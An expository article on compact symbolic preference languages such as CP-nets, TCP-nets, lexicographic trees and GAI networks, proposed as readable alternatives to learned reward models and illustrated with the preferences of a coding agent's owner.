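# Compact symbolic preference languages as an alternative to learned reward models

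## What a preference language is and what it would replace

A preference language is a notation for stating preferences between outcomes precisely enough for a computer to apply them. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed such languages since the 1990s for planning, auctions, voting and the division of goods, where a program needs a person's preferences over far more options than anyone could list. The languages are symbolic because their statements consist of named features, logical connectives and numbers that a person can read. They are compact because a short text determines the ranking of a very large set of outcomes.

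Developers of language models have the same need, since a chatbot or a coding agent needs an objective during training, but they usually meet it with a reward model, a neural network trained on human or AI comparisons to score any piece of text. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) what earns a high score. A compact symbolic language would replace the network, or the part of it that does the ranking, with a text that its owner could read and correct.

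### How a reward model gets its scores

Training a reward model starts with comparisons, because people find it easier and more reliable to pick the better of two answers than to score either one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers then removed the last layer of a language model, which turns the network's internal state into words, and trained the resulting model to output a single number.

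The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still the basis of the most common reward-model objective. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in essentially this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

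Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make people's choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected. A pair adds 0.13 to this sum if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so the pairs that the network gets wrong affect the weights most.

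The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes no probability. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores until the answers its labellers had written averaged zero. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning alone, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons and by its effect on the policy model, the model whose behaviour the developers want to shape. The policy model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

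A learned reward model has a large advantage over a handwritten objective because nobody has to list in advance the features that make an answer good. The model can score a poem, a legal summary or a software patch, including kinds of text that no labeller ever saw. It also predicts the judgments of people who didn't supply its training data fairly well. When OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained on four of them at a time, the reward models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups that had supplied the data. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would have. A written objective doesn't cover any feature its author forgot, and it needs a further step, grounding, to decide which of its features a given text has.

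### Why the weights do not show what it rewards

A comparison records which answer a labeller chose, but not why. A labeller who picks the longer and more confident of two answers may have picked it for its content, its length or its tone, and fitting a reward model to such choices raises the reward for any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answers. What the model learns is spread over millions or billions of weights, none of them labelled "correct" or "polite". *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an opaque black box. It cites a leading reward model whose developers used 26 million preference pairs, far too many for an owner to read as an alternative to inspecting the weights.

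Reading the preference data would not be enough to tell what a reward model rewards, because that also depends on the language model it is built on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are very different from the text that reward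 models score in practice, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot remains uncertain.

Owners find such things out by testing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) examined five reward models, including the one then at the top of a standard leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, erred in the other direction and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. When a right answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To detect each fault, the researchers first had to suspect it and then build answers that differed only in that respect.

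The networks can be partly inspected. Once they knew what to look for, Fein and colleagues could find a direction in a network's internal activity associated with length or hedging, and subtracting it reduced the bias. The method was less successful with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Tools such as *RewardExplainer* (2026), which proposes explanations in words and tests them on altered responses, make the search less dependent on guesswork. Biases are easier to see in a reward that consists of weights on named criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to judgments that a Gemma model had made under Anthropic's written constitution for Claude, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. The fault was already in the judgments, and because the weight was named, anyone could see it and change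 it.

### Attributes, outcomes and orderings

Somebody who wants to write an objective down has to begin by choosing its attributes, the features of an outcome that take one of a few listed values. Consider a coding agent whose owner cares about four of them, each with the values yes and no:

- S: the agent stays within the files its owner gave it.
- A: it asks a person first.
- F: it finishes the task.
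- R: it records its changes.

A lower-case letter means yes, and a bar over it means no. An outcome assigns a value to every attribute, so $s\bar{a}fr$ is the outcome in which the agent stayed within its files, asked nobody, finished the task and recorded what it changed. There are $2^4 = 16$ outcomes.

Preferences over outcomes form an ordering based on the relation "at least as good as". Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If the relation holds between two outcomes in only one direction, the preference is strict. If it holds in both directions, the owner of the preferences is indifferent, and if it holds in neither, the outcomes are incomparable. Lang (2004), in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote*, warns against confusing indifference with incomparability, because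 indifference is a judgment that two outcomes are equally good, while incomparability means only that nobody has expressed a preference. An ordering with no incomparable pairs is total, or complete; otherwise it is partial.

A reward model always produces a total ordering, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this assumes complete preferences, which people may not have. A Bradley-Terry fit doesn't show where preferences are missing, because a predicted probability of one half may mean that the labellers thought two answers equally good, that they split into two firm camps, or that they had no view and guessed.

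A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *Preference Representation* (Endriss, 2009) notes that every total ordering of a finite set has one. It has infinitely many, since any numbers in the right order will do. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) cautions that such numbers may describe preferences in more detail than people have. The extra detail matters when the agent is unsure of the result. With A and R fixed, suppose the owner ranks $sf$ above $s\bar{f}$ and $s\bar{f}$ above $\bar{s}f$. The utilities 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Suppose the agent can either stop, which gives $s\bar{f}$ for certain, or carry on, which risks files outside its remit and has an even chance of giving $sf$ or $\bar{s}f$. If it maximises average utility, the first set of numbers makes it stop (9 against 5) and the second makes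 it carry on (50.5 against 2).

The owner's main wish, that the agent should never leave its files merely to finish the task, can be read more or less strictly. At a minimum, $s\bar{f}$ must rank above $\bar{s}f$ whenever the two outcomes agree on A and R, which settles 4 of the 120 pairs among the 16 outcomes. On the strictest reading, every outcome with $s$ ranks above every outcome with $\bar{s}$, which settles 64. The word "merely" allows any reading in this range. Perhaps the agent may leave its files if it asked a person first, or perhaps a record of the changes makes leaving less bad, though no better than staying. An author has to settle these cases or use a language that allows incomparable pairs.

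A reward model would have to learn the same wish from examples. Suppose labellers chose the unfinished but well-behaved outcome in 95% of the relevant pairs. If the network fitted that rate exactly, it would score this outcome $\ln 19$, or about 2.9 points, above the alternative. Other qualities of the alternative's text, such as a confident closing summary, could offset that difference, so the model would usually prefer the well-behaved outcome but not always.

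### Why the description has to be short

An owner could rank 16 outcomes by hand, but each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number. Ten attributes give 1,024 outcomes and twenty give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. A table with one utility per outcome would then need more than a million entries, as Endriss calculates for bundles of twenty goods. Listing preferences pair by pair would take about 550 billion comparisons. Even a simple utility that counts how many attributes have the value yes needs a table entry for nearly every outcome, although one sentence can describe it.

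No language can express every ranking compactly, however. Distinguishing all the strict rankings of 1,048,576 outcomes takes more than 19 million bits per ranking in any language. Compact languages work because people's preferences tend to have structure. Lang gives the example of a dinner with two courses, a dessert and a wine, each chosen from six options. That makes 1,296 menus, but the choice of wine may depend only on whether there is fish or meat, so a few conditional statements can describe that preference.

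*Compact Representations of Preferences* (Kaci, Lang and Perny, 2020) sorts the main languages into families by the kind of structure they exploit. Conditional rules rank the values of one attribute at a time, given the values of a few others and with all else equal. Their standard form is the conditional preference network (CP-net). Sums of tables, as in a generalized additive independence (GAI) network, give each small group of attributes a table of numbers and add one entry from each table to get an outcome's utility. Weighted or ranked logic states goals as logical formulas and gives each formula either a number, used as a reward for satisfying it or a penalty for violating it, or a rank, which sets the goal's priority.

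### Four questions to ask of a language

An author choosing among these languages has to consider which preferences each can express, how long the written preferences get, how hard they are to compute with, and whether people can check them.

A language's expressiveness is the range of preferences an author can state in it. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008) point out in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* that CP-nets, for example, cannot represent every ordering. If a language cannot represent the owner's ordering, the author has to write down a different one and hope that it is close. More expressiveness is not always better, since it tends to require longer descriptions or more computing time.

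Researchers compare the succinctness of preference languages by translating between them. One language is at least as succinct as another if every text in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially longer, meaning that its length stays within some fixed power of the original length. Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004) observe in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* that an explicit list may be the better choice where the growth is exponential.

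The amount of computation needed depends on the task. Answering a dominance query means determining whether the stated preferences rank one given outcome above another, which can be much harder than finding a best outcome in the same language. A trainer comparing two of the coding agent's attempts needs an answer to a dominance query, perhaps many thousands of times. Expressiveness, succinctness and the amount of computation can all be analyzed with proofs, and *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021) compares a range of languages on all three.

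Whether people can check the text has to be tested by experiment, and the older literature offers little evidence. Coste-Marquis and colleagues credit logical languages with "a good readability" and a likeness to the way people state preferences in ordinary speech, but they did not test this with readers. Chevaleyre and colleagues list closeness to human thinking among the aims of a good language, but concede that it is harder to assess than the others. For the coding agent, a test could give the owner forty rules, one of which lets the agent go outside its files to finish the task, and check whether the owner finds that rule.

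## Writing conditional preferences as a CP-net

Each statement in a CP-net, the standard language for conditional rules, compares only outcomes that agree on every attribute except the one it ranks. People usually intend a similar restriction without stating it. Somebody who says that a round table is better than a square one means only that it is better than a square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) takes this example from the philosopher Hansson, who described such preferences as ceteris paribus, Latin for "all else being equal".

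### Graph, tables and flips

A CP-net consists of a directed graph and a set of tables. The graph has a node for each attribute, and an arrow runs from X to Y if the value of X can change which value of Y the author prefers. X is then a parent of Y. Each attribute has a conditional preference table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the attribute's own values from best to worst. An attribute without parents has a single row.

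The owner of the coding agent always prefers it to stay within its files, to finish the task and to record its changes. Whether it should ask a person depends on where it works. Inside its own files a question only takes up somebody's time, but before going outside them the agent should ask. The graph therefore has one arrow, from S to A, and the tables have five rows:

| Attribute | Condition | Ranking |
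|---|---|---|
| S (stays within its files) | none | $s \succ \bar{s}$ |
| F (finishes the task) | none | $f \succ \bar{f}$ |
| R (records its changes) | none | $r \succ \bar{r}$ |
| A (asks a person first) | $s$ | $\bar{a} \succ a$ |
| A (asks a person first) | $\bar{s}$ | $a \succ \bar{a}$ |

The row for S ranks the two outcomes in each of eight pairs, one pair for each combination of values of A, F and R. The rows for F and R also cover eight pairs each, and the two rows for A cover four each. Together the five rows directly rank 32 of the 120 possible pairs.

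To compare outcomes that differ in several attributes, a program has to chain the rows together. A worsening flip changes one attribute to a value that the applicable row ranks lower. Apt, Rossi and Venable, in *CP-nets and Nash equilibria*, call one outcome better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads down from it to the other. Here is such a chain for the agent:

$$s\bar{a}fr \;\succ\; safr \;\succ\; \bar{s}afr \;\succ\; \bar{s}\bar{a}fr$$

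At the first step the agent asks a needless question, at the next it leaves its files even though it has asked, and at the last it leaves them without asking. No row compares $s\bar{a}fr$ with $\bar{s}afr$, which differ in both S and A, but the chain does. Counting all such chains raises the number of settled pairs from 32 to 74 and leaves 46 pairs incomparable.

Boutilier and colleagues instead define a net's meaning through complete rankings of the outcomes. A ranking satisfies the net if it agrees with every row, and the net implies a preference only if every satisfying ranking contains it. They prove that this definition gives the same result as the chains whenever the arrows form no cycle. In that case, if no chain joins two outcomes, a person could rank either one higher without contradicting any row.

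The arrows also create priorities that the author never wrote down. In the chain above, $safr$ violates the row for A and $\bar{s}afr$ violates the row for S, yet the net ranks them. Boutilier and colleagues point out that, under the ceteris paribus reading, violating a parent's row is worse than violating a child's. This rule only compares one violation with one other. In one of their examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. The diner prefers fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish, and prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These three tables settle 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight menus. The remaining pair is fish with vegetable soup and red wine, and meat with vegetable soup and white wine. The first menu violates only the main-course preference, while the second violates the soup and wine preferences, which are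 lower in the graph. The tables allow either order.

### When the best outcome is out of reach

Finding the best outcome takes one pass through the graph, from parents to children, giving each attribute the value its row ranks highest. S has no parents and gets $s$. A then gets $\bar{a}$, the highest-ranked value in its row for $s$. F and R get $f$ and $r$, so the best outcome is $s\bar{a}fr$.

The same pass works when some values are already fixed. Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical record viewer that uses this pass to lay out a page. By default, the viewer hides a CT image and shows an X-ray with its regions marked. If a doctor zooms in on part of the CT image, the viewer holds that choice fixed and repeats the pass over the other attributes. The page then shows the X-ray unmarked, with a summary of the notes. Likewise, an owner who learns that the coding agent has already left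 its files can fix $\bar{s}$ and get $\bar{s}afr$ as the best remaining outcome.

Now suppose that the agent cannot finish the task without editing a file outside its remit. This rules out no single value, only the combination of $s$ and $f$. Two of the remaining outcomes have nothing available above them:

- $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$: the agent stays within its files, asks nobody, leaves the task unfinished and records what it did.
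- $\bar{s}afr$: the agent asks a person, goes outside its files, finishes the task and records what it did.

The owner's main wish concerns exactly this kind of choice, and under the five rows the two outcomes are incomparable.

To see why, we can follow the improving flips from each outcome. In $\bar{s}afr$ the attributes A, F and R already have the values their rows rank highest, so the only improving flip changes S and leads to $safr$. From there the only improvement is to drop the needless question, which leads to $s\bar{a}fr$, the best outcome. Every outcome in this chain has $f$, so the chain never reaches $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$. From $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ the only improving flip finishes the task and leads straight to $s\bar{a}fr$, so that chain never reaches $\bar{s}afr$. Since neither S nor F has a parent, no improving flip can change $s$ to $\bar{s}$ or $f$ to $\bar{f}$. Two outcomes therefore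 cannot be compared if one is better on S and the other is better on F. The five rows are consistent with an owner who puts scope above everything and also with one who puts finishing above everything.

A CP-net can leave some outcomes unranked, and adding more rows of the same kind would not help. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2013) gives the smallest example. With two independent attributes, preferences for $a_1$ over $a_2$ and for $b_1$ over $b_2$ identify the best and worst of the four outcomes but leave $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$ unranked. This is easy to overlook because people stating preferences usually have the best outcome in mind, but it matters when that outcome is unavailable. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) illustrates this with a man who prefers black to white for both jacket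 and trousers. His only clean clothes are a black jacket and white trousers in velvet, and a white jacket and black trousers in silk, and he may not mix the fabrics. Choosing between the two outfits requires knowing whether the color of the jacket or of the trousers matters more to him.

### Putting scope above everything else

The most direct repair is a stronger kind of statement, which lifts the "all else being equal" condition for attributes that the author names. Wilson, in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*, defined a logic with more expressive conditional statements that keeps important properties of CP-nets, including an efficient way to generate best outcomes under simple conditions. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, write the general form as

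$$\alpha \mid V : w \geq w'$$

Here $\alpha$ is a condition that both outcomes must meet, $w$ and $w'$ are the values to compare, and $V$ lists the attributes that may take any values in either outcome. Every attribute that appears in none of these places must be the same in both. One of their examples is a traveller who would rather leave now than next month, whatever the city and the means of transport. The owner of the coding agent can write

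$$\top \mid \{A, F, R\} : s \geq \bar{s}$$

where $\top$ is a condition that always holds. In words, $s$ is better than $\bar{s}$ whatever A, F and R are. The ordinary row for S differs only in that its $V$ is empty. With the stronger statement, a program can go from $\bar{s}afr$ to $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ in a single step, and every outcome with $s$ ranks above every outcome with $\bar{s}$. The five rows settled 36 of these 64 pairs, so the new statement adds 28.

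An owner should look at the worst consequence of such a statement before adopting it. This one ranks $sa\bar{f}\bar{r}$, where the agent asks a pointless question, finishes nothing and records nothing, above $\bar{s}afr$, where it asks before leaving its files, finishes and keeps a record. Some owners would want the opposite. Because $w$ and $w'$ may cover several attributes at once, they can write

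$$\top \mid \varnothing : \bar{s}af \geq s\bar{a}\bar{f}$$

so that, with R equal, leaving after a question and finishing beats staying and not finishing. This is consistent with the five rows but contradicts the statement that puts $s$ first whatever the rest. (Attribute A covers only whether the agent asked. If the person's answer matters, and it probably does, the owner needs another attribute for it.)

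### Stating that one attribute matters more

People often say that one thing is more important than another. A TCP-net (tradeoffs-enhanced CP-net) supplements a CP-net's tables with such statements and draws them as another kind of arrow. Brafman and colleagues define "X is more important than Y" to mean that if two outcomes differ only on X and Y, the one with the better value of X is preferred, regardless of Y.

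For the agent, "S is more important than F" is the weakest reading of the owner's wish, with $s\bar{f}$ above $\bar{s}f$ if all else is equal, but combined with the row for A it goes further:

$$s\bar{a}\bar{f}r \;\succ\; sa\bar{f}r \;\succ\; \bar{s}afr$$

The left-hand step removes an unnecessary question, and the right-hand step applies the importance statement. The chain closes the gap, but it also implies that asking a person never justifies leaving the files just to finish, even though the owner wrote no statement about that. An owner who disagrees has to restrict the importance statement to outcomes with $\bar{a}$.

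TCP-nets allow such restrictions through a table of conditional importance. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a smoker flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. A stopover matters more to the smoker than a business-class seat on a daytime KLM flight, but the seat matters more on a daytime British Airways flight because Heathrow has few places to smoke. The table has no entry for KLM night flights, so neither attribute is ranked above the other.

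An importance statement compares only two attributes, with everything else equal. Suppose the owner declares S more important than F and also more important than R. Scope still does not decide every comparison, since $s\bar{a}\bar{f}\bar{r}$ and $\bar{s}afr$ remain incomparable. An improving chain can change $\bar{s}$ to $s$ only once, and at that step it may give up F or R but not both. Brafman and colleagues deliberately left out importance statements about three or more attributes, because they thought people would not find them natural to make and that they would reduce the computational advantages of the graph. The general statement is safer than a collection of pairwise ones for an author who means "scope before everything".

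Attributes with more than two values need extra care because any improvement in the more important attribute outweighs any loss in the other. If S recorded whether the agent touched zero, one or several outside files, touching one instead of several would outweigh finishing the task. Brafman and colleagues mention a traveller who would accept a less favoured airline, but only one of the top few, for a better departure time. They suggest merging the two attributes into one and ranking the combinations directly.

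### A tree that ranks every outcome

A lexicographic preference tree also expresses priority, but it compares outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, by the first place where they differ. In *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues use a version in which each node holds one attribute and a ranking of its values, and every attribute appears exactly once on each branch. To compare two outcomes, a program starts at the root and follows the branch that matches them while they agree. At the first node where they differ, the program prefers the outcome whose value ranks higher there and ignores the attributes further down.

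The preferred values and the order of importance may change from one branch to another. Booth and colleagues describe a computer buyer who wants a laptop above all. For laptops, colour is the next most important attribute, and the buyer prefers yellow to black. For desktops, the buyer prefers black to yellow, but the type of DVD drive matters more than colour, so they would choose a yellow desktop that writes discs over a black one that only reads them.

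A tree for the coding agent could look like this:

```
               S: yes over no
              /              \
        if S is yes       if S is no
             |                 |
      F: yes over no    A: yes over no
             |                 |
      R: yes over no    R: yes over no
             |                 |
      A: no over yes    F: yes over no
```

When the agent stays inside its files, its priorities are to finish the task, then keep a record, then avoid needless questions. When it goes outside them, its priorities are to ask, then keep a record, then finish. The outcome $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ is preferred to $\bar{s}afr$ because they differ at the root, where staying inside the files is preferred. If the agent left its files in both outcomes, the node for A is compared next, so asking but neither finishing nor keeping a record, $\bar{s}a\bar{f}\bar{r}$, ranks above finishing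 and keeping a record without asking, $\bar{s}\bar{a}fr$.

Fargier and Mengin show how to turn any such tree into general statements, one per node. Each statement's condition is the path leading to the node, and its free part $V$ contains the attributes further down the branch. The agent's tree becomes seven statements. The root gives "$s$ over $\bar{s}$ whatever A, F and R are", and the node below it on the left gives "if $s$, then $f$ over $\bar{f}$ whatever R and A are". The tree is consistent with all five rows of the CP-net, so the owner can treat it as one way of completing them.

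The table below shows how many pairs of outcomes each version ranks. The middle column counts only pairs in which the agent stays within its files in one outcome and goes outside them in the other.

| Specification | Pairs settled between $s$ and $\bar{s}$ (of 64) | All pairs settled (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| The five rows | 36 | 74 |
| Five rows; S more important than F | 48 | 86 |
| Five rows; S more important than F and than R | 60 | 98 |
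| Five rows; $s$ over $\bar{s}$ whatever the rest | 64 | 102 |
| The tree | 64 | 120 |

The tree's complete ranking is convenient for a program that has to choose, but the owner must decide things they may have no view on. For instance, the tree ranks $safr$ above $s\bar{a}f\bar{r}$, which makes a missing record worse than a needless question. Neither the five rows nor the statement about scope implies this. Fargier and Mengin allow trees whose branches stop early, which leaves outcomes incomparable if they agree on every attribute along the branch. Stopping after S would avoid the arbitrary choices, but it would also lose the preference for finishing the task. An owner who wants to put scope first without adding other preferences should probably keep the five rows and add the general statement.

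### Mistakes that are easy to write

Conditional rules can look sensible one at a time and still contradict one another. Suppose the owner decides that questions and records should depend on each other. If the agent has asked somebody, it should record its changes so that the person can check them, but if it has asked nobody, a record is clutter. If there is a record, a question is unnecessary, but without one the agent should ask. With S and F held equal, these four rules give

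$$ar \;\succ\; a\bar{r} \;\succ\; \bar{a}\bar{r} \;\succ\; \bar{a}r \;\succ\; ar$$

so every outcome is better than itself and none is best. Apt and colleagues use a net of the same form to show that a CP-net need not have an optimal outcome. The cause is a cycle in the graph, with an arrow from A to R and another back. A cycle isn't always fatal. If the owner wanted a question and a record either to go together or both to be absent, the graph would contain the same cycle, but the rules would be consistent, with $ar$ and $\bar{a}\bar{r}$ as two unbeaten outcomes.

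Avoiding cycles is the simplest protection. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a net with full tables and no cycle always has a ranking that satisfies it. Their proof constructs the ranking by taking an attribute without parents, sorting the outcomes by it, and repeating within each group, much as a lexicographic tree does. An author who needs A and R to depend on each other can merge them into one attribute with four values. Boutilier and colleagues found some natural uses for cycles in web page layout, where the best form for each part depends on its neighbours. In other domains they had trouble inventing a reasonable cyclic net, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important.

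The guarantee doesn't cover loose rules written in place of complete tables. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) gives a two-rule example that also applies to the agent. Suppose the owner starts with "outside its files, asking is better than not asking" and adds "outside its files and with the task finished, not asking is better". The owner probably means the second rule as an exception, but a ceteris paribus language treats it as another rule. When the agent has left its files and finished the task, both rules apply and rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders. This happens even though the graph has no cycle, since its only arrows run from S and F to A. The best outcome, $s\bar{a}fr$, is also unaffected, so an owner who checks only that outcome will not discover the contradiction. A full table prevents the contradiction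 because each combination of parents' values gets exactly one row.

Full tables, however, grow quickly. Each yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so an attribute with ten such parents needs 1,024. Fargier and Mengin give a case in which this is wasteful. Suppose the owner wants the agent to mark its work as ready only if it has passed all ten checks. A CP-net needs all 1,024 rows to express this, but eleven rules would be enough, one for the case where the work passed every check and one for each check it might have failed.

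Parents with many values cause the same problem. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) describes a trader whose preferred form of payment depends on a price between 1 and 1,000 dollars. The table has a thousand rows but only two different rankings, because the trader prefers a cheque up to 50 dollars and a credit card above that. Two rows with price ranges can replace it. An author can also remove any parent whose value never affects the ranking. Apt and colleagues show that this leaves every comparison unchanged.

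The mistake that matters most for the coding agent is treating incomparable outcomes as equally good, which Lang warns against. Under the five rows, $\bar{s}afr$ is incomparable with both $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ and $sa\bar{f}r$. If a program recorded both pairs as ties, the two outcomes in which the agent stayed would also have to be equally good. But the row for A ranks one of them above the other, so no set of scores can satisfy that row and both ties.

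Sorting the outcomes hides the problem but doesn't solve it. Boutilier and colleagues describe a fast method for listing outcomes in an order consistent with every row, and suggest using it to show products to a customer, where any such order will do. For the agent, some of these orders put $\bar{s}afr$ above $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ and others put it below. If a trainer used one of them as a reward, whether the agent may leave its files would depend on a detail of the sorting program.

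Owners who really are indifferent can say so, but even this is risky. Suppose an owner doesn't mind whether the agent stays within its files, provided that it asks when it leaves them and not otherwise. Replacing $s \succ \bar{s}$ with $s \sim \bar{s}$, where $\sim$ means "equally good", seems to express this. With F and R equal, the rows now give

$$s\bar{a} \;\succ\; sa \;\sim\; \bar{s}a \;\succ\; \bar{s}\bar{a} \;\sim\; s\bar{a}$$

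and $s\bar{a}$ is better than itself. The owner meant that $s\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}a$ are equally good, but the rows make staying and leaving equal for each fixed value of A, which is a much stronger claim. Merging S and A into one attribute avoids the contradiction. If the attributes stay separate, indifference between two values is safe as long as every child's table has the same rankings for both.

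## Adding numbers with generalized additive independence networks

The five rows of the CP-net left the coding agent's most important choice open because they do not state how much anything matters. An owner can close the gap by giving points to attribute values, or to combinations of values that affect each other, and letting a program add the points up. A utility function of this kind is a generalized additive independence (GAI) model:

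$$u(x)=u_1(x_{I_1})+u_2(x_{I_2})+\dots+u_m(x_{I_m})$$

Here $x$ is an outcome and each $I_j$ is a set of attributes. The term $x_{I_j}$ is the part of the outcome that concerns those attributes, and $u_j$ is a table with one number for every combination of their values. The sets may overlap, so the same attribute can appear in several tables. The owner of the coding agent might write three:

| Table | Entries |
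|---|---|
| $u_1(S,A)$ | $s\bar{a}$ 10, $sa$ 8, $\bar{s}a$ 4, $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ 0 |
| $u_2(F)$ | $f$ 2, $\bar{f}$ 0 |
| $u_3(S,R)$ | $sr$ 0, $s\bar{r}$ −1, $\bar{s}r$ 0, $\bar{s}\bar{r}$ −5 |

S appears twice because leaving the files changes the value of a question and the value of a record. A missing record subtracts one point inside the files and five outside them.

To score an outcome, a program looks up one entry in each table and adds them. The outcome $\bar{s}afr$, in which the agent leaves its files, asks, finishes the task and keeps a record, gets 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. The outcome $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$, in which the agent stays in its files, doesn't ask, doesn't finish and keeps a record, gets 10, so the agent should stay. Comparing two outcomes takes six lookups, whereas comparing them with a CP-net may require searching for a chain of flips.

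The totals run from 12 down to −5 and agree with all five rows of the CP-net. They strictly rank 118 of the 120 pairs and tie the other two. One tie is between $safr$ and $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$, which both score 10 because finishing earns two points and a needless question loses two. The CP-net left this pair incomparable, but the numbers commit the owner to treating the two outcomes as equally good, even if the owner never thought about them. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* counts it as an advantage that GAI models can represent complete rankings, most of which simple CP-nets cannot represent, but a sum of tables cannot leave any pair incomparable.

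### What the owner accepts by adding

The plain additive model has one table per attribute, and the tables do not overlap. A scoring sheet that adds up points for separate criteria has the same form. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes it as the model of choice in most applications. The additive model cannot express the owner's view of questions, because it would have to give asking the same value inside the files and outside them.

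Lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, show what an additive utility function cannot represent. Suppose the agent always finishes and keeps a record. In the first lottery, it has an even chance of staying without asking ($s\bar{a}$) or leaving after asking ($\bar{s}a$). In the second, it has an even chance of staying and asking needlessly ($sa$) or leaving without asking ($\bar{s}\bar{a}$). The agent stays half the time and asks half the time in both lotteries, so any additive function gives them the same average utility. The owner clearly prefers the first, in which the agent asks exactly when it should, and $u_1$ gives it an average utility of 7, compared with 4 for the second.

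*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives a similar example with health and wealth. A person assigns utility 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. Equal chances of all four combinations average 2, but an even chance of both or neither averages 2.5. In *Expected Utility Networks*, La Mura and Shoham (2013) note that an additive model of two yes-or-no attributes requires the utilities of "both" and "neither" to have the same sum as the other two. Here the sums are 5 and 3, so the additive model fails. La Mura and Shoham prefer a multiplicative definition of independence. If health triples a person's utility whatever their wealth, the two attributes are independent under this definition even though the sums differ.

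In the 1960s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn found the general condition for adding tables. Two lotteries have the same marginals on a set of attributes if each combination of those attributes' values has the same probability in both lotteries. Fishburn proved that a utility function is a sum of tables over given sets exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals on each set. In the plain additive model, each set contains one attribute. For the coding agent, the sets are {S, A}, {F} and {S, R}, so the owner may care which values of S and A occur together.

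The condition still rules out some preferences. Compare an even chance of $s\bar{a}fr$ or $\bar{s}a\bar{f}r$ with an even chance of $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ or $\bar{s}afr$. Both lotteries have the same marginals on all three sets, and both average 8. They differ only in whether the agent finishes when it stays or when it leaves, and an owner who uses these tables must be indifferent between them. An owner who thinks work finished outside the files is worth less has to put S and F in a common table, and can discover this before choosing any numbers.

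Bacchus and Grove gave the condition its present name and brought it into artificial intelligence. They drew the structure as a graph, with an edge between two attributes if the owner cares how their values are combined even when everything else is fixed. In the coding agent's graph, S has edges to A and R, and F has none. The missing edge between A and R means that, for a given value of S, the owner doesn't mind whether questions and records tend to occur together. An owner who would accept a record in place of a question needs a table that contains both.

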